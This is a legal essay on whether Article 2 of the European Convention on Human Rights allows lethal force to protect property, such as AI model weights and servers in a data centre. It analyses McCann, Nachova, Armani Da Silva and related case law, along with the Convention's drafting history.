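# Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights and lethal force to protect property, including AI model weights and hardware

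## What Article 2 permits and why theft is not on the list

The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in Rome in November 1950, is a treaty in which the member states of the Council of Europe promise to respect basic rights. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life and lists the purposes for which a state may use lethal force, which do not include protecting property.

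Suppose thieves are carrying servers, or a drive of AI model weights, out of a European data centre, and a guard there has a gun. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model is very expensive, but anyone who copies its weights can run it without paying for the training. The servers hold specialised chips, which are costly and which export controls prevent some buyers from getting legally. Thieves might come in person because chips have to be physically taken, and because carrying out a drive avoids the company's monitored network. Whether the guard may shoot depends partly on the Convention and partly on national criminal law, and the two can differ.

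### The three purposes

Article 2 has two paragraphs. The first requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and then forbids intentional killing except in carrying out a death sentence. (Protocols 6 and 13 to the Convention have since abolished the death penalty for the states that accepted them.) The second paragraph holds the list. A death does not breach the Article if it results from force "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of these purposes:

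- defending "any person from unlawful violence" (the defence purpose);
- making a lawful arrest, or stopping a lawfully detained person from escaping (the arrest purpose);
- lawful action to quell a riot or insurrection.

Only the defence and arrest purposes could justify force by the guard at the data centre, because a burglary is not a riot. Under either purpose, the force must also be absolutely necessary, which means strictly proportionate to the purpose. The European Court of Human Rights ("the Court") developed this test in *McCann v United Kingdom*.

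Article 2's list omits crime prevention as well as property. Article 8, on private life, lets a state interfere for the sake of national security, the prevention of disorder or crime, or the rights of others. A government may therefore be able to justify reading a burglar's messages on the ground that it was preventing a theft, but it cannot justify shooting the burglar on that ground alone. *The right to life* (Korff, 2006), a Council of Europe handbook, contrasts Articles 8 to 11, which allow restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", with Article 2, which requires absolute necessity and has its own shorter list of aims. Korff represented the applicants in *McCann*, so he is not neutral on the use of force, but here he is quoting the judgment.

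The Convention protects property in Article 1 of the First Protocol, which gives "every natural or legal person" a right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions. Companies have relied on this right before the European Court of Human Rights, so an AI company can complain there if a state seizes its servers without justification. But, as Korff notes, a company does not have a "life" in the sense of Article 2.

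Article 2 can apply even if the thief survives. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's Registry prepares and which does not bind the judges, cites *Makaratzis v Greece* (2004), in which Greek police shot and wounded a motorist during a chase. Article 2 can apply to such a case if the officers' conduct "by its very nature" put the person's life at serious risk. The Court considers the degree and type of force and the injuries, and it describes these cases as exceptional. Other ill-treatment by state agents normally falls under Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. The Court takes a similar approach when the attacker is a private person, so a guard who aims at a thief's legs may still be using potentially lethal force, even if the thief recovers.

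### How firmly the list is closed

The Court construes Article 2 strictly because, according to its guide, the Article is among the most fundamental in the Convention and, with Article 3, enshrines a basic value of democratic societies. Zacherl (2010), in *Leben gegen Leben?*, a Vienna dissertation on Article 2 and counter-terrorism, likewise treats the exceptions as exhaustive. A state defending a shooting must bring it under one of the three permitted purposes, however valuable the stolen object was.

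It would be a poor argument to call theft from a company unlawful violence against "any person" under the defence purpose, even though a company is a person for some Convention rights. The defence purpose is read strictly, and this argument would treat the quiet removal of a drive as violence and the loss of an asset as comparable to an attack on a human being. When a United Nations body debated the same phrase in 1950, the Philippine delegate objected that "any person" would cause confusion and that violence might be mental as well as physical. A better argument would be that the stolen model endangers people's lives, but it would still have to show that the force was used to defend people from unlawful violence.

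Article 15 lets states suspend many Convention rights in wartime or in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It lets them suspend Article 2 only "in respect of deaths resulting from lawful acts of war" (quoted in Schabas, *The Right to Life*). A government that declared a peacetime emergency over the theft of a strategically important model would therefore still be limited to the same three purposes.

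Schabas also remarks that the Court has in effect read Article 2 as a guarantee that nobody loses their life "arbitrarily", the looser word that other human rights treaties use. That is a fair comment on the general trend in the case law, but the text of Article 2 still lists the permitted exceptions, and defending property is not one of them.

### How property came to be left out

The United Kingdom proposed the list of exceptions in Article 2. The first proposals in the Council of Europe, in August and September 1949, spoke only of "security of life and limb" and then of "security of the person", with no exceptions. Schabas recounts the later drafting in *European human rights law*, a chapter of his book on the abolition of the death penalty. The United Kingdom pressed for a full enumeration and gave the Strasbourg experts a draft almost identical to one it was promoting at the United Nations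 for the future International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Some experts resisted. The ministers received two alternatives, a general statement of the right and the British list, and a conference of senior officials combined them in June 1950. The Committee of Ministers adopted the result on 7 August 1950.

In the British draft, printed in a United Nations compilation of governments' comments, the riot clause also covered action "for prohibiting entry to a clearly defined place" closed on grounds of national security. The final Article omits those words. If they had been kept, a state might have designated a data centre as such a place and claimed that the clause permitted force against intruders. It would have been harder to apply the clause to thieves leaving with a drive, because it referred only to entry.

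According to Zacherl, the United Kingdom itself removed the words on closed places in a further amendment, and the June conference adopted the text without them. She gives no reason. In March 1950, France had complained at the United Nations that the sub-paragraph on riots and closed places might be abused, since some states had killed opponents in operations ostensibly carried out for those purposes. That complaint may have had some influence in Strasbourg, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because it applied equally to the riot clause, which stayed.

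None of the Strasbourg drafts that Schabas and Zacherl reproduce mentions property, but it came up in the United Nations debate on the parallel British text. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of the 139th meeting* (1950), Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the meeting and spoke for the United States, objected to having a list at all. She thought that an article in that form "seemed intended rather to authorize killing". She also named seven situations that the British draft omitted, including ejecting an intruder from private property, preventing trespass, arson and attempted burglary, and defending the home.

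The British delegate, Hoare, answered that the Commission had already considered a proposal, at its 1949 session, for an exception covering force used to protect private property. The United Kingdom had no objection, but the Commission did not approve the proposal, so the British text left it out. He added that the text dealt with such cases anyway, because trespass could lead to arrest. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of the 140th meeting* (1950) shows that he was ready that afternoon to accept a sub-paragraph on property, although his government had thought it unnecessary in the light of British experience. He said that arson and burglary were crimes, and that stopping them was a matter of lawful arrest.

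This record contains evidence against both sides of the argument. The omission was not an oversight, at least at the United Nations, where delegates raised property more than once and the British text went forward without it. A. H. Robertson, writing in the *British Yearbook of International Law* in 1950, warned that any exhaustive list risked "unintentional omissions which may later be constructed as deliberate exclusions", but property does not appear to be an unintentional omission. On the other hand, the government behind the list believed that the arrest purpose would cover most of the cases a property exception would, and a lawyer for the guard could quote Hoare to that effect.

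It would probably not help the lawyer much, because Hoare was speaking about a different treaty, and the Court later read the arrest purpose much more narrowly than he did, in *Nachova v Bulgaria*. The Convention's own records offer little to counter the case law. Schabas reports that the published preparatory works contain no commentary on Article 2 and give little help in interpreting it. *Travaux préparatoires de la Convention*, the European Court of Human Rights' table of the working papers its library holds on each Article, lists none for Article 2.

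Unlike the Convention, the United Nations' draft covenant eventually left the exceptions unstated and said that nobody should be "arbitrarily" deprived of life. In annotations of 1955, the United Nations set out the exceptions that delegates had proposed, including killing in defence of property. A government can at least try to argue under the covenant that shooting a thief was not arbitrary, whereas under the Convention it must first identify a listed purpose.

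Malta seems to have read the list as excluding the defence of property. When it ratified the Convention in 1967, it declared that the defence purpose would apply there "also to the defence of property", within limits. It would hardly have needed to do so if Article 2 already covered property. The declaration, in the United Nations' *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1967), ties the extension to two provisions of the Maltese Criminal Code. One concerns repelling people who climb or break into an inhabited home, or its connected outbuildings, at night. The other concerns defence against someone who commits or attempts theft or plunder with violence. Malta's constitution is broader. The text in the University of Nottingham's *Self-defence*, a collection of national provisions, allows reasonably justifiable force "for the defence of property" without either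 of those limits. Even Malta's declaration would not cover force against thieves who take a drive from a data centre without threatening anyone.

### Three duties, and who owes them

Article 2 requires a state not to take life outside the listed exceptions, to protect life by law, and to investigate effectively when there is reason to think someone has died in breach of either of the first two duties.

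Article 2 covers private guards through its duty to protect life by law. Korff points out that Articles 8 to 11 require a legal basis for restricting a right, while Article 2 requires the law to protect the right itself. That law must be accessible, reasonably precise and foreseeable in its effects. A country that allows armed guards in data centres therefore needs rules on opening fire that a guard can find and understand. The duty also covers killings by people unconnected to the state. Zacherl traces the Article's opening sentence, on protection by law, to a draft of the United Nations covenant. The United Nations annotations record that most delegates there wanted states to protect life against private persons as well as public authorities. Lawyers call this duty a positive obligation because it requires the state to act.

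Article 2 does not mention a duty to investigate. The Court derived it in *McCann*, reasoning that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be ineffective in practice if nobody reviewed whether their killings were lawful. It read Article 2 together with Article 1, which requires states to secure the Convention rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. The investigation must be independent, adequate and prompt, with some public scrutiny and a role for the dead person's family.

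Only states owe these duties under the Convention. The state must justify a shot fired by a police officer, soldier or state guard as its own act under the second paragraph of Article 2, but when a private security guard fires, it answers for its laws, precautions and investigation. In *Collins*, which concerned a householder who had held an intruder in a headlock, the English High Court examined whether the law on householders' self-defence protected life as Article 2 requires. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the Union's institutions, and member states when they implement Union law. Its right to life is also in Article 2, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Article 2* notes. Article 52(3) of the Charter gives corresponding rights the same meaning and scope as in the Convention, so the Charter permits lethal force for the same three purposes and adds no exception for property.

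An Article 2 case over a fatal shooting at the European Court of Human Rights is a complaint against a government, usually brought by a relative of the person killed. If the Court finds a violation, it can order the state to pay compensation, but it cannot convict or imprison the guard who fired, or overturn an acquittal. Whether the guard committed an offence under national law is for a criminal court to decide, and what the guard believed at the time may be decisive there.

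The two inquiries influence each other. In many European countries, Korff observes, the Convention overrides ordinary legislation, and national judges are supposed to follow the Court's reading of it. Still, the two inquiries can reach different results. If a private guard shoots a fleeing thief and a court convicts the guard of manslaughter, the state may have met its obligations under Article 2 by outlawing the killing, investigating it, and punishing the guard. If national law instead allows deadly force to save property and the court acquits the guard on that basis, the thief's family may have a case against the state for having such a law.

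## McCann v United Kingdom: force to save lives

On 6 March 1988, four plain-clothes soldiers from the Special Air Service (SAS), a British army unit specially trained to counter terrorism, shot dead three members of the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican paramilitary group, in Gibraltar. The soldiers believed that the three were about to set off a car bomb. There was no bomb in the car, and none of the three had a weapon or a detonator. In *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they were saving lives, but held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had breached Article 2 because of how the authorities had planned the operation and briefed the soldiers.

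### The briefing and the shooting

The British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the IRA was planning an attack, probably on the changing of the guard on Tuesday 8 March. The SAS went to Gibraltar to help the local police arrest the bombers. The Ministry of Defence's rules of engagement allowed a soldier to open fire only if he had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was doing, or was about to do, something likely to endanger life, and only "if there is no other way to prevent this". The soldier had to give a warning first, unless this was clearly impracticable or the delay could lead to death or injury.

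At a midnight briefing, a Security Service officer named the suspects as Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, and said they were dangerous and would almost certainly be armed. The intelligence officers expected a car bomb with a radio detonator. They thought a timer unlikely because a recent IRA bomb with a timer, at Enniskillen in Northern Ireland, had caused many civilian casualties. Police witnesses later remembered hearing about both timers and radio detonators. The soldiers left convinced that it would be a "button job", a bomb that any of the three could set off by pressing a button hidden in their clothes. Their commander told them that the suspects would probably press it if challenged.

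On Sunday 6 March Savage parked a white Renault where the guard usually assembled. A watcher saw him fiddle with something between the seats. McCann and Farrell crossed the border on foot and joined him. All three looked at the car and then walked away. An army bomb-disposal adviser, "Soldier G", inspected the Renault from outside for less than two minutes. He noticed a rusty aerial on a fairly new car and reported a "suspect car bomb", by which he meant he could not rule one out. The soldiers in the street believed there was definitely a bomb. At 3.40 p.m. the police commissioner signed a form handing control to the military.

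The soldiers said that McCann looked round, saw one of them and moved his hand suddenly across his body, and that Farrell grabbed at her handbag. Two soldiers shot them both. Savage, who had walked off in another direction, spun round at the noise, and two other soldiers shot him when his arm went down towards his pocket. By coincidence, a passing patrol car had sounded its siren at about the same moment. Five bullets hit McCann, eight hit Farrell and sixteen hit Savage. All four said they had shot to kill.

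Keys in Farrell's handbag led the Spanish police to another car and then to a car park in Marbella. There, two days after the shooting, they found 64 kg of Semtex explosive, four detonators and two timers, not yet connected. The Spanish police concluded that the bomb was meant to explode during the parade on 8 March. The intelligence officers had been right about the planned attack and its date, but wrong about the detonator.

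### Strict proportionality

An inquest in Gibraltar heard 79 witnesses, and its jury decided by nine votes to two that the killings were lawful. The jury considered whether the force was reasonable, a looser test than the Convention's. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, applied Article 2 itself and found no violation, by eleven votes to six. The Court disagreed with the Commission about the result but adopted its reading of the second paragraph of Article 2. On that reading, the paragraph mainly describes situations in which a state may use force that might unintentionally cause death, rather than occasions when it may kill someone on purpose.

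In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the force used was strictly proportionate to the aim of defending the people of Gibraltar from unlawful violence. According to the government, a bomb of the size found in Spain would have killed or maimed everyone in the car park and severely injured people in nearby buildings, including a school and an old people's home. Even deliberate killing could be a proportionate response to a danger of that size. But force can be weighed only against a purpose listed in Article 2, so the price of a stolen object does not count towards proportionality.

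The Court added that it must give killings, especially deliberate ones, "the most careful scrutiny", and that it must examine the planning and control of an operation as well as the conduct of the people who fire.

A government defending a law that allows more force than Article 2 might quote one passage of the judgment. Gibraltar's constitution allowed "reasonably justifiable" force, including "for the defence of property" and to prevent crime. The families argued that the domestic law was too vague and fell short of Article 2's standard of absolute necessity. The Court replied that the constitution resembled Article 2 except in its standard of justification, and that the difference between "reasonably justifiable" and "absolutely necessary" was not great enough to establish a breach "on this ground alone". It did not comment on the words about property. The passage is weak support for a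 property exception because the Court also said that it does not review national laws in the abstract, and nobody had suggested that the soldiers fired to protect property. It does show that a broad clause in a national constitution will not by itself put the state in breach when its agents' orders are narrower. The Court noted that the rules of engagement carefully reflected the substance of the Convention standard.

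### Honest belief

The soldiers did not in fact need to shoot anybody. But the Court held that force may be justified where the person using it honestly believes that it is needed and the belief seems valid at the time "for good reasons", even if it turns out to be mistaken. A stricter rule, it said, would place an unrealistic burden on states and their officers, and might endanger the officers' lives and other people's. The soldiers had believed what their superiors told them, so their actions did not in themselves breach Article 2. The nine dissenting judges agreed on this point.

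The rule covers only force used "in pursuit of one of the aims" in Article 2. If a guard mistakes a thief's torch for a pistol, the Court may accept the mistake because it concerns a danger to a person. If the guard knows that the thief is unarmed and harming nobody, but sincerely believes that the law allows shooting to save a server, that belief has nothing to do with defending anyone.

*McCann* left some doubt about whether "for good reasons" meant reasons that an outsider would find good or reasons that seemed good to the person who fired. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights settled the point in *Case of Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016). In July 2005, the day after four failed bombings on London's transport network, police were watching a building they had linked to one of the suspects. Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian who had nothing to do with the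 bombings, lived in another flat that shared the same street entrance. Officers followed him to an underground station, and two of them shot him several times after he had sat down on a train. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, and his cousin complained to the Court about that decision.

In English law, people who use force to defend themselves or others are judged on the facts as they honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was unreasonable. Its reasonableness matters only as evidence of whether they really held it. The Grand Chamber found this close enough to the Court's own test. The Court tries to put itself in the position of the person who fired, and mainly considers whether that person honestly and genuinely believed the force was necessary. If the person had no reasons that seemed good at the time, the Court will probably not accept that the belief was honest. The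 Grand Chamber noted that the Court had never found a violation because an honest belief in the need for self-defence was based on poor reasons. It had found violations where it did not accept that the belief was honest, or where the degree of force was wholly disproportionate.

Four of the seventeen judges dissented. Three of them, writing together, argued that *McCann* had set two conditions, an honest belief and objective grounds for the mistake, and that the majority had played down the second. They feared that police officers who killed through gross negligence might escape criminal liability. The wording of *McCann* gives their argument some support, because "for good reasons" would add little if an honest belief were enough. National courts nevertheless now have to work with the majority's reading.

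In *Armani Da Silva*, the European Court of Human Rights decided only whether the investigation could lead to the punishment of those responsible, and held by thirteen votes to four that it could. The family had settled its civil claim and did not ask the Court to decide whether the operation complied with Article 2. Three judges thought that a complaint about the killing itself would have had to succeed. An English jury had already convicted the office of London's police commissioner, as an employer, of health and safety offences. The prosecution's case was largely about planning: the firearms team was not at the building when de Menezes left, nobody stopped him before he boarded a bus, and the control room did not learn of the watchers' doubts about who he was. The judge fined the office £175,000, with £385,000 in costs.

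### Planning and control

The Court decided *McCann* by asking whether the authorities had planned and controlled the operation so as to minimise the use of lethal force "to the greatest extent possible". Ten judges thought they had not, for several reasons, starting with the decision not to stop the suspects at the border.

The authorities had photographs of the suspects, knew their names and aliases, and had an arrest group near the frontier. They let the three in because they wanted all of them present, with enough evidence to convict them. The European Court of Human Rights held that the danger to the population outweighed the risk of a weak prosecution. It said that if the authorities really believed a bomb might be coming in, letting it in was "a serious miscalculation". The dissenters answered that if the suspects had been arrested at the frontier, the police might have had to release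 them for lack of evidence, and the forewarned IRA could have tried again.

The majority also criticised what the soldiers had been told. The ceremony was two days away, so the three might have been on a reconnaissance trip. An expert at the inquest had explained that a radio detonator would normally need three switches. A bomber who left two of them on would risk a flat battery or an accidental explosion. Above all, Soldier G had reported a "suspect car bomb", but the soldiers were told it was definite. The authorities had passed on "a series of working hypotheses" as certainties, and this made lethal force "almost unavoidable".

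The soldiers' training made these errors more dangerous, because they had learned to keep firing, once they had started, until the suspect was dead. Commanders who send out soldiers trained this way must take "the greatest of care" over the information they give them. The majority also doubted whether the soldiers had been trained to consider shooting to wound.

The nine dissenters objected to judging the authorities with hindsight. The authorities had to act on incomplete information, and the suspects were trying to reveal as little as possible. In the dissenters' view, a court should fault a decision only if what the authorities knew at the time should have led them to choose differently. They thought that a wounded bomber might still press a button, and that the soldiers would have had to act the same way whether they suspected a bomb or were certain of one. They also stressed the role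 of chance, since without the siren the suspects might not have made sudden movements and the soldiers might have arrested them without firing.

The objection is strongest on the decision at the border, where both courses carried serious risks and the majority did not explain what the police should have done with suspects they could not charge. It is weaker on the briefing, because Soldier G's own report made clear at the time that he had not confirmed a bomb. The Court split ten to nine, and a majority of the Commission had found no violation, so reasonable judges could differ over how the standard applied to these facts. The judges agreed on the standard itself, and later judgments have continued to use it.

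The Court said it was not assessing anyone's criminal responsibility. The families' lawyers had conceded that a criminal court might well have acquitted the soldiers. The Court ordered the United Kingdom to pay £38,700 in costs, less legal aid, but awarded no damages because the people killed had been intending to plant a bomb.

### Force that the Court accepted

The European Court of Human Rights case *Bubbins v. the United Kingdom* (2005) is closer to ordinary guarding because it began with a report of a burglary. One evening in February 1998, a woman in Bedford saw someone's legs disappear through the kitchen window of her boyfriend's flat and called the police. The man inside was her boyfriend, Michael Fitzgerald, who was extremely drunk and had left his keys in a pub. He pointed a replica handgun that looked real at the first officer to reach the window. Armed police surrounded the flat,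 and for well over an hour he appeared at doors and windows with the gun and ignored shouted orders to put it down. At about 8.20 p.m. he aimed at the officers from an upstairs window, and one of them shouted a last warning and then shot him.

The Court found no breach of Article 2 in the use of force. The officer had honestly believed that his life and his colleagues' lives were in danger, and a court "detached from the events at issue" could not substitute its own view for that of someone reacting in the heat of the moment. The planning had flaws. The girlfriend had told the police early on that Fitzgerald owned a replica. The man in the flat had given his name on the telephone as "Mick", and nobody checked this with her. No trained negotiator had arrived. But the Court was wary of "the wisdom of hindsight", much as the *McCann* dissenters had been. It gave weight to the police's repeated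 warnings, their refusal to storm the flat, and their training and supervision. The police were there because of a suspected burglary, but the shot was justified only by the gun that Fitzgerald was pointing at them.

In *Giuliani and Gaggio v Italy* (2011), the Grand Chamber considered a fatal shooting during the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa. Demonstrators attacked a jeep of the carabinieri, Italy's military police. A young carabiniere inside, already hurt, fired his pistol and killed Carlo Giuliani, who had picked up a fire extinguisher. The Court accepted by thirteen votes to four that the carabiniere had honestly believed he and his colleagues were in danger. By ten votes to seven, it also found no breach in the planning of the policing; the majority thought nobody could have predicted an attack of that kind at that place. In *Armani Da Silva* the Court later relied on the case for the principle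 that it should look at events from the position of the person who fired.

### Scrutiny and the authorities' control of events

Two judgments about mass hostage-taking in Russia explain why some operations get more latitude than others. In *Finogenov v Russia* (2011), armed Chechen separatists had held about 900 people in a Moscow theatre in October 2002 and placed explosives among them. The security forces pumped in a narcotic gas before storming the building, and well over a hundred hostages died. The Court said it could sometimes depart from the rigorous standard of absolute necessity where the authorities had acted under great time pressure and with little control of the situation. It therefore accepted the decision to storm the theatre and use the gas. It looked more closely at the rescue, because the authorities had had time to prepare for it and were by then in control. It found that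 the rescue violated Article 2, citing poor coordination and a lack of medical help for people whom the gas had predictably affected.

*Tagayeva v Russia* (2017) concerned the siege of a school in Beslan in September 2004, in which more than 330 people died. The authorities had been warned some days earlier of an attack on a school in the area, and the Court found that they had done too little to prevent it. The Court accepted that the security forces could use force against the hostage-takers, but not that they could use tank guns, grenade launchers and flame-throwers on a building that still had hostages in it. So even extreme pressure does not excuse every choice of weapon, and the Court may examine what the authorities did in the days before an emergency more strictly than what they did at its height.

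A fixed site with permanent guards is near the controlled end of this range. A struggle in a corridor may be over in seconds, and the Court would probably give a guard who fired in it the same allowance it gave the officer in *Bubbins*. But somebody decided in advance, without time pressure, how many guards to post, what weapons to give them, what locks and barriers to install, and what orders to give on opening fire.

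### Orders for armed guards

If the guards are state agents, the Court's review of a shooting would include those orders. The rules of engagement in Gibraltar are a reasonable model, because they allowed a soldier to fire only when there was no other way to stop a danger to life. An order to fire when equipment was about to leave the building would direct guards to use force for a purpose that Article 2 does not list. The purpose of making an arrest would not justify such an order, given the Court's decision in *Nachova*.

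*McCann* also affects what supervisors tell guards. Suppose a control room hears that intruders "may be armed" and radios that they are armed. A guard who shoots a man reaching into his jacket may honestly believe the man is armed, and may have a defence under national law, while the state is in breach because of the radio message. The same could happen if managers knew of a planned break-in and let the thieves reach the server hall to catch them with stolen goods, when they could have stopped them at the fence.

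## Nachova v Bulgaria: shooting unarmed people to arrest them

The police may lawfully arrest a thief who carries a drive out of a data centre. Article 2 allows force "to effect a lawful arrest", and its text does not distinguish between arresting a murderer and arresting a pickpocket. Arrest therefore looks like the best argument for a guard who shoots a fleeing thief. The guard could claim that they were making an arrest rather than protecting property, and that they had no other way left to make it. Hoare, the British delegate, took much the same view of burglary at the United Nations in 1950.

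The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights rejected most of this argument in *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005). A military police officer had shot dead two unarmed fugitives as they ran away.

### The shooting in Lesura

Kuncho Angelov and Kiril Petkov were 21-year-old conscripts in the Construction Force, a branch of the Bulgarian army that built apartment blocks. In 1996 they were serving sentences of nine and five months for repeated absence without leave. Both also had convictions for theft. On 15 July they ran away, unarmed, from a building site outside the prison and went to the home of Angelov's grandmother in the village of Lesura.

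Four days later an anonymous caller told the military police where the fugitives were. A colonel sent four officers under a Major G. and told them to take handguns and automatic rifles "in accordance with the rules". He described the fugitives as "criminally active", a term used for anyone with a conviction or under suspicion, and told the officers to use whatever means the circumstances required. At least two of the officers knew one or both of the men, and one had arrested Angelov at the same house before.

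When the jeep drew up, the two men escaped through a window and ran. Major G. shouted warnings, fired his Kalashnikov several times into the air and then fired at the ground beside them. As they climbed a second fence, he shot at them from about 20 metres. He testified that he had aimed at their feet, and that they would have got away once they were over the fence. Both died on the way to hospital. A bullet had hit Angelov from behind, but Petkov's wound was in the chest, and the pathologist found that the shot had come from the front.

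Regulation 45 of the military police's own rules let officers use firearms to arrest a serviceman who had committed a "publicly prosecutable" offence, a category that includes petty theft, and who did not surrender after a warning. The officer first had to shout and fire a shot in the air, and had to protect the fugitive's life "as far as possible". The prosecutors decided that Major G. had complied, closed the case and dismissed the families' appeals.

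### The rule on arrest

A Chamber of seven judges unanimously found a breach of Article 2 in 2004. Bulgaria accepted that finding and asked the Grand Chamber to reconsider only whether Bulgaria had discriminated against the two men, who were Roma. The Grand Chamber re-examined the whole case anyway, but it laid down its rule on arrest without hearing anyone argue against it. That has not weakened the rule. The European Court of Human Rights applied it again later in 2005, in *Kakoulli v Turkey*, where Turkish soldiers had killed an unarmed man who entered the buffer zone in Cyprus. The 2025 edition of the Court's guide still includes the rule.

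Under Nachova, officers may put life at risk to make an arrest only where the force is absolutely necessary. In principle, it cannot be necessary where they know that the person "poses no threat to life or limb" and do not suspect them of a violent offence, even if the officers lose the chance to make the arrest.

The first condition depends on what the officers know. In Lesura they must have known that the men were harmless, and Major G. could see that they were unarmed. An officer who honestly believed a fugitive was armed would be in a different position under *McCann*. But before an arrest operation the authorities must analyse the information available, including, "as an absolute minimum", the offence and any danger the person poses. The Court found a violation in *Pârvu v Romania* (2022), where police mistook a man for a dangerous fugitive and shot him in the head during a planned operation.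 Guards who had watched intruders on camera for ten minutes would need a good explanation for not knowing whether the intruders were armed.

The second condition concerns the offence, and theft is not a violent offence. The Grand Chamber mentioned the men's convictions for theft in the same sentence as their lack of any record of violence. The rule would therefore still protect a professional burglar with a long record.

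The guard's argument about arrest fails under the last part of the rule because it treats force as "necessary" whenever nothing else would have worked. The Court's test also requires strict proportionality, so a shot may be the only way to stop someone and still not be absolutely necessary. The rule may reward people for running, but the Court accepted that consequence and cited its earlier condemnation of the shooting of unarmed people trying to leave East Germany.

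Letting a suspect escape often does less harm than it seems to, because the police can try again. In Lesura they had a jeep, it was the middle of the day in a small village, and they already knew where Angelov tended to hide. The harm may be greater when the suspect has a stolen drive, since thieves could copy the model weights before the police caught them, but the rule has no exception for this.

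The rule covers any potentially lethal force, so Major G. would have broken it even with a single careful pistol shot, and aiming low did not help him. The Court also called his force "grossly excessive", because he had a handgun but chose a rifle on automatic, with which he could not have aimed accurately. Nobody had explained Petkov's chest wound, so the Court could not rule out that Petkov had turned round to surrender.

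### Suspects who are dangerous or violent

The prohibition in *Nachova* applies only where both conditions are met. Suppose thieves threaten a receptionist with a knife on their way in, then drop it before they run. The guards now suspect them of a violent offence, so the prohibition does not apply, but shooting them would still be lawful only if the state could show that the force was absolutely necessary.

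The Grand Chamber did not explain how much past violence counts once the danger has passed. Bulgaria's Supreme Court had held in 1995 that an arrest might justify risking the life of someone in hiding after a serious offence "such as murder, rape or robbery". The Grand Chamber quoted this without approving or criticising it. But it said that national rules must make the use of firearms depend on both the offence and the threat, which suggests that a violent past would seldom be enough on its own.

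If the suspect is dangerous at the moment of arrest, the defence purpose usually applies as well. In *Mendy v France* (2018), the Court accepted the shooting of a mentally disturbed man who was threatening someone with a knife. *Toubache* and *Ghaoui*, also against France, concerned the harder question of when a suspect driving away is dangerous.

### Kelly and the stolen car in Belfast

An older decision, the European Commission of Human Rights' *Kelly v. the United Kingdom* (1993), gave the arrest purpose a much wider scope. Soldiers killed a 17-year-old at the wheel of a stolen car. He and four other youths were driving around Belfast one night in January 1985, and one of them tried to steal a second car outside the home of a member of the security forces. Soldiers began to set up a checkpoint. The driver reversed into an army Land Rover, rammed a waiting car, slightly injuring two soldiers,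 and forced his way past. The soldiers fired 14 or 15 rounds as the car went by.

The boy's father sued the Ministry of Defence and lost. The judge found that the soldiers had genuinely and reasonably believed the car's occupants were terrorists, because joyriders or drunks would not have driven like that. The soldiers could either shoot at the driver or let the car go. The judge accepted that the shots would probably kill or badly injure the driver, but thought that letting active terrorists return to killing would be a graver harm. He therefore held that the soldiers had used reasonable force "in the prevention of crime", which the domestic statute allowed.

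In Strasbourg the father objected that this allowed soldiers to kill to prevent an unspecified crime in the remote future. The Commission agreed that crime prevention does not appear in Article 2, but thought it unnecessary to examine the point because the soldiers had also been trying to make an arrest. It relied heavily on the judge's findings and rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

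The outcome of *Kelly* may be compatible with *Nachova*. The soldiers believed that the occupants were terrorists, and the driver had just endangered several people, so neither condition for the prohibition was met. The Commission's reasoning fits later case law less well. It described the purpose of the arrest as preventing future terrorism, which in effect readmitted crime prevention as a justification. It also did not consider whether better planning could have avoided the shooting, although the soldiers had a caltrop, a spiked device for puncturing tyres, in their Land Rover and had not had time to lay it. Since *McCann*, the Court has had to examine planning too. *Kelly* also carries less weight than *Nachova*, a Grand Chamber judgment, because it is an admissibility decision by a body that no longer exists.

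A government could still cite *Kelly* if soldiers shot people who had broken violently through a checkpoint and whom they reasonably took for terrorists. The case would not help a guard who shot a thief, because the Commission treated the theft of the car only as one of the grounds for suspecting terrorism. If the soldiers had realised they were chasing joyriders, the justification the Commission accepted would not have applied.

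### United Nations standards

The *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), adopted by a UN crime congress in Havana, are stricter than *Nachova* about suspects who have been violent but are no longer dangerous. They are not a treaty, but the Grand Chamber referred to them in *Nachova* when it set out what national firearms law should contain.

Principle 9 lets law enforcement officials fire at people to defend themselves or others against an "imminent threat of death or serious injury", or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may also fire to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. In every case, they may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient. Principle 16 applies a similar test to prisoners who try to escape, so it would also have protected Angelov and Petkov. Under Principle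 8, a public emergency does not justify departing from these limits.

*General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the Human Rights Committee, interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee monitors that treaty, and its general comments carry weight but are not binding. The Committee considers that officials may not use potentially lethal force to stop a suspect or convict escaping from custody unless that person poses a serious and imminent threat to other people's lives or bodily integrity. It also considers that private people may use such force to defend themselves or someone else only if the threat involves imminent death or serious injury.

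Neither document lists property among the grounds for lethal force, and neither expressly excludes it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, did exclude it in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014). He wrote that officials may not intentionally use lethal force merely to safeguard "other interests such as property", and that they must let a thief run off rather than kill him if he is not about to hurt anyone. In his account, necessity concerns how much force an aim requires, and proportionality limits how much force that aim can justify. Only protecting people from death or serious injury can justify lethal force. This is one expert's reading, but it leads to the same result as *Nachova* for an unarmed thief.

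### Precise rules on firearms

In *Nachova*, the Court also found that Regulation 45 itself breached the duty to protect life by law. The regulation was unpublished, and in practice it permitted lethal force to arrest a soldier for "even the most minor offence". Once officers had shouted and fired into the air, it did not require them to assess the offence or the threat. The Bulgarian Supreme Court's case law did require proportionality, but this did not change the Court's finding, because the prosecutors had not applied that case law.

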